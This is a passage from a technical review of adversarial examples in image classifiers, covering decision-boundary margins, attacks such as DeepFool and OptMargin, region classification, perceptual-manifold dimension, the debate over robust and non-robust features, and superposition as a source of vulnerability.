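A lower bound requires a proof that no input within a distance ε of *x* gets a different answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local robustness verification this way. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the Reluplex verifier to check how close an attack had come to the minimum possible distance. For each network and norm, it took ten images and all nine wrong labels, found adversarial examples with a strong attack, and then used Reluplex to search for the closest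 ones. Some searches ran out of time, which is why surveys of many images usually report only upper bounds.

A common tool for these surveys is DeepFool, an attack designed to find small changes. It treats the network's scores as linear near the current image. If *f*ₐ is the score of the current class and *f*ᵦ that of a rival, the distance to the boundary between them is then

$$\frac{|f_b(x) - f_a(x)|}{\|\nabla f_b(x) - \nabla f_a(x)\|_2}$$

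DeepFool approximates the boundary with each rival class as flat, moves the image to the nearest of these flat boundaries, and repeats from there until the network's label for the image changes.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, call any point on a decision boundary a flip point. They search for the flip point closest to an input *x* by minimising the distance to *x* over points where the network gives two classes equal scores and no other class a higher one. Their network distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10 using 200 wavelet coefficients that summarise each image, and it classifies 84.05% of test images correctly. The search could miss the closest flip point, but several different optimisers almost always converged to the same point.

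For one image, a standard attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 ended at a distance of 0.494, although the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. The two directions were only 12.7 degrees apart, but the attack continued well past the boundary because this kind of attack maximizes the network's confidence in a wrong answer within the budget, rather than minimizing the distance to one. The length of the perturbation is therefore a poor estimate of the margin.

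A single linear estimate, without DeepFool's repetitions, underestimated the distance to the boundary instead, by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of it and by a factor of 20 or more for some images further away. Moving in the estimated direction until the label changed worked much better. On average, the label changed at 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, though for 7% of the images the path left the range of legal pixel values before that happened.

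Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also followed the network's scores along straight lines between pairs of flip points. The two classes did not stay tied along these lines, as they would on a flat boundary. This need not conflict with the nearly straight slices that Ford and colleagues drew around single images, because a surface can be almost flat over the length of one margin and still bend a lot between distant points. The regions themselves seem well connected. Of the lines between correctly classified test images of ships, 89% stayed entirely within the "ship" region, and one or more of these lines formed a path between every pair of images.

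### How margins differ between images and change during training

Margins vary widely within a single dataset. In the ship-and-plane network, some points were less than 0.01 from their closest flip point, while one image was 2.14 away. An attack with a budget of 0.5 would fail on that image and on many others, and the failure wouldn't show how much farther away the boundary is. Robust accuracy has the same limitation because it only counts the margins above one threshold and doesn't show how they are distributed.

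Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average margin during training by running DeepFool on random samples of training and test images after every epoch. Their main example was a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average margin jumped after one epoch, then declined, steeply at first and more slowly later. Training and test images had about the same margins throughout. A simpler network on MNIST showed a milder decline, even though its test error had little room to fall. The researchers left their CIFAR-10 graphs for a later version of the paper.

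DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, so part of the decline could occur because the attack gets better at finding the nearest boundary point as training proceeds. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the figures with other attacks and with verification.

They have no firm explanation for the decline. They doubt that the network is too small to combine accuracy with wide margins, because adversarial training of the same architecture kept the margins much higher. On MNIST it nearly doubled the average L2 margin, although the attacks used in training were limited in L∞. They also doubt that overfitting is the cause, because margins shrank while the test error was still falling. The kind of tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe would be compatible with a falling test error, since a boundary that tilts along a direction in which images hardly vary loses almost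 no accuracy.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, under both ordinary and adversarial training. An ordinary mistake on a natural image is thus usually only a short distance past the boundary. If adversarial examples are ordinary errors, as the boundary account suggests, they should have similar surroundings, including a nearby boundary.

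Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the total size of a network's decision boundary, the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. They scatter random points over a region and run FGSM from each with a very small perturbation budget. The points whose label changes lie in a thin tube around the boundary, and the volume of a thin tube is roughly proportional to the size of the surface inside it. A smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The relation was less stable in fully connected networks.

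This is compatible with the finding that the boundary moves towards the images as accuracy improves, because a surface can be small and still run close to the data. Boundary volume measures a network's complexity, but it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can cause an error.

### What surrounds an adversarial example

If a decision boundary were flat near an image, slightly more than half of the immediate neighbourhood of a point just beyond the boundary would have the wrong label, and the rest would have the original one. A defence called region classification happens to test this, because it takes 100 random points from a small cube around the input and returns the most common label among them.

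In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) ran region classification on examples from an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. If the boundary were flat, region classification would restore the correct label at most about half of the time. It restored 95% of the MNIST examples and 71% of the CIFAR-10 examples. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 1,000 random perpendicular directions from each CIFAR-10 example, and found that a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. The region with the wrong label must therefore be narrow where these examples sit, with the boundary curving around them.

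They then built an attack, OptMargin, that avoids such narrow places. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify both the altered image and 19 copies of it, each shifted by a fixed random vector. On CIFAR-10 the shifts have an L2 length of 1.74. The altered images were on average about 0.25 from the originals, compared with 0.18 for the attack that stops at the boundary. With this extra 0.07, the network still misclassified the images under most random noise, and region classification got only 5% of them right. So narrow and wide parts of the wrong region lie almost equally close to an image, and a minimal attack ends in a narrow part because it stops as soon as it crosses the boundary.

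Decision boundaries were still generally closer to OptMargin examples than to natural images in random directions, but on MNIST no simple threshold separated the two groups. He and colleagues therefore trained a small network to distinguish them, using all the distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. On the ordinary MNIST network, this detector wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples, which He and colleagues summarise as 90.4% accuracy. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 3.6% and 1.2%, from a test on only 100 examples.

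This experiment compared adversarial examples only with natural images that the network had classified correctly, so its apparent evidence against the boundary account is inconclusive. The account claims that adversarial examples resemble the network's other errors, but the experiment did not examine the surroundings of naturally misclassified images. Mickisch and colleagues found that those images also lie unusually close to the boundary, so they might have triggered the detector as well.

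Detection also depends on how far an attack moves the input. FGSM moves it by the full amount allowed, often well past the boundary. A detector trained on FGSM examples did much worse, flagging 20.0% of natural CIFAR-10 images as adversarial and missing 32.9% of the attacks. On ImageNet the rates were 39% and 41%, not much better than guessing.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured the surroundings with a single number. A point's persistence is the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label:

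$$P\big[f(x + \eta) = f(x)\big] \geq 0.7, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They computed it for natural images and for adversarial examples designed to be classified as a chosen wrong class. The scales differ between datasets, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Network | Persistence of natural images | Persistence of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
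| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

An adversarial example could have low persistence even if the boundary were flat, because a point at distance *d* from a plane has a persistence of about 1.9*d* on either side, so any example just past the plane has low persistence. The path between an image and its adversarial version gives better evidence. On a flat boundary, persistence would fall towards the crossing and recover at the same rate beyond it. For a goldfinch image whose adversarial version VGG16 misclassified as an indigo bunting, persistence dropped at the crossing and stayed low on the far side, which Bell and colleagues read as a boundary that curves in favour of the original class. When they added more noise to the adversarial image,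 "indigo bunting" quickly became less common and "goldfinch" was again the most common label until other classes overtook it. In some of their other examples, the original class never returned.

The single-layer network in the table reverses the pattern. Its adversarial examples were more stable than natural digits, and they required changes about 2.8 times as large as those needed to fool the convolutional network. Adversarial examples therefore lie in narrow error regions in the more complex networks, where small changes suffice, but not in every network.

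An attacker can also push examples much further past the boundary than OptMargin does. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) note that random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, yet a gradient attack needs only a few steps to push the image into any class the attacker chooses. Noise sends an ordinary adversarial example back to its original class. Yu and colleagues then attacked a standard network on 1,000 ImageNet images, optimising the examples also to withstand noise. After about 100 steps, the examples began to resist noise as well as natural images did. But they had moved so far into the wrong region that a new attack needed more steps to get them out than it needed for a natural image. By 400 steps of the first attack, the typical ranges of steps the new attack needed for the two groups hardly overlapped.

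An adversarial example can't be deeper inside the wrong class than the length of its perturbation, because the original image is a point with a different label. Yu and colleagues also measured depth in gradient steps rather than distance, and an attack can need many steps because the gradients are small. The result still matters for the boundary account. Natural images are so close to boundaries that a change too small to notice can move an image further inside the wrong class, by this measure, than natural images usually are inside their own.

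Attackers who tried to pass both tests at once had more difficulty. At a setting that wrongly rejected 20% of natural images, the detector caught 49% of the examples from the strongest such attack. The rest got through, so examples that imitate both properties of a natural image exist, but they are harder to find.

### Regions of confident error

Salvatore and colleagues survey the wrong regions directly, far from any photograph. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%:

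$$PM = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where *D* is the number of colour values. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clip the pixels to their legal range, and stop once the probability passes 90%.

They measure the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along its principal directions:

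$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals *k* if the cloud varies equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. It gives only a lower bound on the dimension unless the number of samples is extremely large.

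| Network | Colour values per image | Participation ratio of natural images in a class | Participation ratio of the network's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| Normally trained ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

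For the CIFAR-10 network, the neighbour-based measure gave a dimension of at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would.

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text and has no fixed list of classes. For CLIP, the region consisted of images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a given text, although real photographs reach only about 0.3 with a description such as "an image of a cat". The region was just as wide when the text was a string of random letters, so its size has little to do with the concept the text names.

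Every region where the network is more than 90% confident has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network, because the probabilities change continuously with the pixels and so every image above 90% has a small neighbourhood that is also above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. The search starts from noise, and a million images of pure noise, the number of samples used for CIFAR-10, would have a measured ratio of about 3,063. The measured 3,060 therefore shows that the search reached 90% confidence while leaving the noise almost as evenly spread as before. The samples look like static, and their frequency spectrum is as flat as that of white noise. The result still shows that a small change to almost any patch of static can make the network classify it confidently as a cat.

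To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is what remains in the directions it has. With *D* = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of the region, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

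The ellipsoid must be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close, because if *R* is near zero, the two terms add up to *D*/6 = 512 whatever *d* is. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, four times the L2 length of the largest change that the usual 8/255 budget allows. The model explains why confident regions are closer than random points are to each other, but not why they are within an attacker's reach.

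Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the average squared distance from random noise to the class region was about 600 where the participation ratio was lowest and fell towards zero as the ratio rose. Repeating the search for the "truck" class from natural images of other classes gave distances that were strongly correlated with those from noise and slightly shorter. All of these distances are upper bounds, because the search follows the gradient and may not reach the nearest point in the region.

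A nearby region of confident error is a stronger finding than a nearby boundary. Two classes are tied at a boundary, and beyond it there may be only a thin region where the wrong class barely leads. Rejecting low-confidence answers would catch errors in that region, and shifting the boundary slightly would remove them. Neither remedy works at a point where the network gives a wrong class a probability above 90%.

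Across the 18 networks, robust accuracy also falls as the dimension rises. The most robust networks have a participation ratio of about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times that of natural images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratios for horse, dog and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and samples from those regions were recognisable as the animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise.

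Salvatore and colleagues take this as support for their view that high dimension is the fundamental cause of adversarial examples, but the correlation fits other explanations equally well. The robust networks had defensive training, which pushes wrong classes away from the training images. That alone would shrink the confident regions, and the lower dimension would then be a by-product of robustness. The link between dimension and distance may also come partly from the method, because the search has to change the noise more to reach a distant region, and this leaves a less evenly spread cloud.

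The fixed threshold of 90% also makes the dimensions harder to compare. Normally trained networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks give them only 60% to 70%. The region above the threshold therefore contains most photographs of the class for a normally trained network, but excludes the typical photograph for a robust one. Some of the difference in dimension could come from the robust networks' lower confidence rather than the shape of their regions. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients, and for two pairs of network and class, one of them involving the Bartoldson model, the search never reached 90%.

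None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of these regions. A much better test of the causal claim would be to lower this dimension while keeping the rest of the training fixed, then measure robust accuracy.

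## Experiments that change the training data or the representation

Comparing trained networks can show that robustness correlates with another property, but not which causes the other. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one thing and retrain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the training images. They argue that ordinary photographs contain many non-robust features, and that networks rely on them because ordinary training doesn't discourage it. Later experiments changed how much room a network has to store what it learns.

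### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot g(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the attacker's budget:

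$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y \cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so on average the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

For a linear feature *g*(*x*) = **w**·*x* and an L2 budget, the second expectation is easy to work out. The attacker can lower *y*·*g*(*x*) by ε times the length of **w**. Because the feature has variance 1, that length must be 1/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of **w**. What remains of the correlation is therefore

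$$\rho - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

Suppose two features are equally useful, with ρ = 0.5, and an attacker has a budget of 0.5. If the images vary a lot along the first feature's direction (*s* = 5), the attack lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4. If they vary little along the second's (*s* = 0.2), the attack lowers it to −2, more than reversing it. Ordinary training treats the two features alike because both lower the loss equally.

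This gives a reason for the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with averages **μ** and −**μ** and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹**μ** to choose the class, which gives large weights to directions with little variance. Suppose the class averages are at ±1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.05 along another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either direction alone gives 84% accuracy, and both together give 92%. But the most accurate boundary for both directions is tilted 87 degrees from the one that uses only the first, and its distance from the class averages is 0.1 instead of 1.

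Tanay and Griffin attributed such tilts to overfitting, which left it unclear why two networks would tilt the same way. In the setting that Ilyas and colleagues analyze, the tilt improves accuracy on new data, and the data determine its direction, so networks trained on separate samples should share it. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that adversarial training there blends the learned covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on low-variance directions.

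### Training on images without the brittle patterns

Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network decide what to keep. Let *R*(*x*) be the activity in that network's last layer before the class scores. For each CIFAR-10 training image *x*, they started from a different training image, chosen at random, and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

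$$\|R(x_r) - R(x)\|_2$$

The result, *x*ᵣ, is given the label of *x* and shares the features of *x* that the robust network uses. The rest of its content comes from the random starting image, so it is unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these "robustified" images, without attacks during training, and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

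| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

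With the same training procedure, the training images alone determined whether the network had almost no resistance or a fair amount. The control rules out rebuilding the images as the cause. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not lower the accuracy much further, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the resistance.

But these budgets are small compared with the L2 length of the perturbations that the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows. The new network is also still far less robust than the one that supplied the features. Part of this gap comes from testing on ordinary photographs. On robustified test images, the new network's accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 62.49%.

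### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment does the reverse and keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took a normally trained network with loss *L* and changed each training image *x* slightly so that the network assigned it to another class *t*:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \leq \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

They gave the altered image the label *t*. With ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, people can hardly tell the altered image from the original, so the training set looks full of labelling mistakes, such as cats labelled "deer". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

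They chose *t* at random for one training set, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. For the other, they always chose the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog". The visible content in this second set was misleading, because a network that relied on it would classify every cat in the test set as a deer.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
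|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network thus recognised many of the cats in the test set, although it had never seen an image that looked like a cat to a person and was labelled as one. After training on the next-class images, it gave test images the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class's label, which the visible content of the training images would suggest, 16.2% of the time. When the researchers built the same training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The small changes produced by attacking that network apparently contained little that a new network could learn from.

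Accidental wiggles in a boundary would not produce this result. Suppose the first network, through a quirk of its training, is more likely to predict "deer" when a certain corner pixel is bright, although that pixel has nothing to do with deer in real photographs. An attacker could exploit the quirk by brightening the pixel. A second network trained on the altered images would learn that a bright corner means "deer", which would not help it classify real photographs. It can do well on real photographs only if the changes contain patterns that really do accompany deer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replying to published comments.

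One of those comments, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested a less interesting explanation for the random-label result, that an attack pushing an image towards "deer" might add a faint trace of ordinary, robust deer features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten features that were provably robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, against 10% for guessing, so such traces do account for some of the 63.3%, and possibly more than a linear classifier can detect. With next-class labels it reached only 6.81%. The next-class experiment is therefore better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because leakage of robust features doesn't seem to explain its result.

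Another comment, by Eric Wallace, pointed out that a new network can also learn from unaltered photographs labelled with an existing network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and explain it in the same way. If a moderately accurate network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass a frog, and a second network trained on such mistakes will learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. This seems to support the boundary account, because ordinary misclassified photographs and adversarial examples both contain real evidence for the wrong class and in that respect involve the same kind of error.

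The size of the effect varies considerably between studies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 21.9% instead of 43.7%. They also tested whether non-robust features are dataset artefacts unrelated to the object or small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They ran the same network on robustified test images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the network had learned only unrelated artefacts, it should have scored below chance. It scored between 11% and 14% on most of the CIFAR-10 versions, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but 22% to 25% on nine ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to be parts of patterns that people also see.

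A feature's usefulness also depends on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Training sets that contained only non-robust features worked well for the supervised network but much worse for the other three, while robust features were useful to all of them. Non-robust features extracted from the self-supervised networks did not transfer to other methods. Ilyas and colleagues are right that these features belong to the data, but the ones a network learns appear to depend on its training task.

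### Shared features as a cause of transfer

If two networks rely on the same non-robust feature, a change that reverses the feature should fool both. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer even between networks that are not copies of each other, since each could have learned the feature from its own sample of the data.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network architectures. They made the next-class training set by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and trained each architecture on that set. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the altered images. The same held when they counted only attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker wanted.

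Five points on a graph are weak evidence of a cause. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50, or is better at learning faint patterns, could do well on the first measure and badly on the second even if no specific feature is responsible. A better test would change the perturbations and keep the architecture fixed, as one of the paper's critics did.

### Errors that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples with no useful features in them. The attack has a target network *f* and ten helper networks *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, which have the same architecture but started from different random weights. For an image with correct label *y* and a wrong label *t*, it minimises

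$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term makes the target network output *t*. The second keeps the helper networks classifying correctly, which discourages changes that would push networks in general toward *t*. Nakkiran tested the altered images on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, and used them to repeat the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10.

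| Attack | Fools the target | Gets the same wrong label from a new network | New network trained on the images: correct labels on the test set | Same network: labels one place further on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

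Nakkiran's attack fooled its target almost as often as PGD did, but the altered images hardly ever fooled another network. A new network trained on them learned only to assign the wrong label based on the visible content. Even when the training images were made with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, unlike the network of Ilyas and colleagues.

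Nakkiran also built a dataset in which adversarial examples arise even though the data contain no brittle patterns. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are around −1 for black and +1 for white, so a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Its prediction then changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. When training stopped after one epoch, the network was robust. The experiment 
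shows in a deep network the overfitting mechanism that Tanay and Griffin had shown only in linear classifiers.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing a network's accidental flaws would therefore not remove those examples. They also added Nakkiran's data to their graph of the five architectures, and the new point fell on the existing trend line. Networks learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's images, and the images almost never transferred. This result supplies the intervention that the graph had lacked, because Nakkiran changed only the perturbations and both quantities dropped sharply together.

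Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on other inputs, so by that definition every dataset contains non-robust features. Goh gave a similar construction, which adds a useless but easily changed component to a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such cases, but their experiment excludes them. An attack on Goh's combined feature would change only the useless component, so the robust one would still indicate the original class. A network trained on the next-class images would therefore fail on the test set.

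Together, the two sets of experiments show that almost every image has at least two kinds of error near it. Some are specific to one network, while others follow patterns in the data that separately trained networks also use. An ordinary gradient attack often finds the shared errors even though it isn't designed to. Requiring models to agree would catch nearly all of Nakkiran's examples, because the attack is designed to leave the other networks' predictions correct. The requirement would be much less effective against an attacker who reversed the sign of the attack's second term to find changes that fool the other networks too.

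The features account adds to the boundary account by explaining why the boundary lies so close to images in certain directions. Moving the boundary away would mean ignoring a pattern that improves accuracy, so an error close to an image need not be arbitrary. Ford and colleagues tied adversarial examples to errors on noisy images but did not explain why networks make so many of these errors. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that noise mainly disturbs the non-robust features, which would also explain why training on noisy images gives some protection against attacks.

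### Features that share space

A network has to store its features as well as find them. Inside a layer, researchers often describe a feature as a direction: the more strongly the feature is present, the further the layer's activity moves that way. A layer with *m* units has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that, at the price of some overlap. If feature *i* has direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, and strength *a*ᵢ, a later layer that looks for feature *j* receives

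$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The sum is interference, and it usually stays small because only a few features are present in any one image. But an attacker can raise many features slightly at once. If a hundred features each overlap with *j* by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for *j*. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes for pixels, with weights in place of overlaps.

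Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a fully controlled task. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each number counts as evidence for one of *k* classes. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into *m* dimensions and then computes *k* scores. When *m* is smaller than *k*, the classes have to overlap, but these networks still classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct label after every attack and count only real errors.

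In such a network, the L2 change that most favours class *b* over class *a* is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_b - \mathbf{w}_a)$$

where *W*ₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and **w**ₐ and **w**ᵦ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD found nearly the same changes without knowing the formula. The cosine similarity between its perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty. If the classes had been at right angles, only evidence for *a* and *b* would have changed. With overlap, the attack also adjusts the evidence for unrelated classes, which is why the changes look arbitrary.

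The formula also predicts when attacks transfer. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so two networks share weaknesses if their classes are arranged the same way up to a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues influenced this arrangement by changing how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. In one condition, evidence for each class appeared independently. In another, classes came in pairs whose evidence tended to appear together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together. In each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

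| Training data | What the data fix about the arrangement of classes | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Almost nothing | 5% |
| Paired classes | The angle within each pair | 33% |
| Classes in a ring | The order of all the classes | 98% |

Networks with different random starts made nearly independent errors when the data did not determine the arrangement, and almost identical errors when it did, so training the networks separately was not enough to make them independent. The experiment also shows that transfer does not require brittle patterns in the data, because every number in the input is valid evidence for its class and the errors come only from the compression.

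When the researchers removed the compression by setting *m* = *k*, the classes settled at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes with *m* fixed. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

Because this network is linear, the boundary between two classes is a flat plane, and **w**ᵦ − **w**ₐ gives its orientation inside the network. The arguments from error rates did not explain this orientation. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as an explanation of it, and therefore as adding to boundary-based accounts rather than competing with them.

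### Whether robustness and superposition move together

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was present to change how many features the networks stored. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. When they added attacked inputs to the training, the resulting networks were more robust and stored fewer features, with about half the average overlap between features found in the ordinary networks.

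The first experiment changes the data along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this, but they think it should weaken the trend they found rather than create it. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on the same kind of data.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this result to the features account. In the same toy network, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2, and labelled the weak ones non-robust before training began. Networks trained with attacks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two highest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces overlap because it discards non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store.

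The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment nearly guarantees the outcome. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length of an input, and the strong features make up most of that length. Under Elimadi's recipe for the data, the budget is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, so a robust network gains little by keeping one. The network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so "non-robust" here describes a feature that is faint, rather than one that predicts a label but is easily reversed. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation for this reason.

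In full-size networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers must estimate superposition. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in these networks, so they could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

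Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used the same tool and reached a different conclusion. They work out the share *p*ᵢ of the total activity that belongs to each unit of the autoencoder, and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

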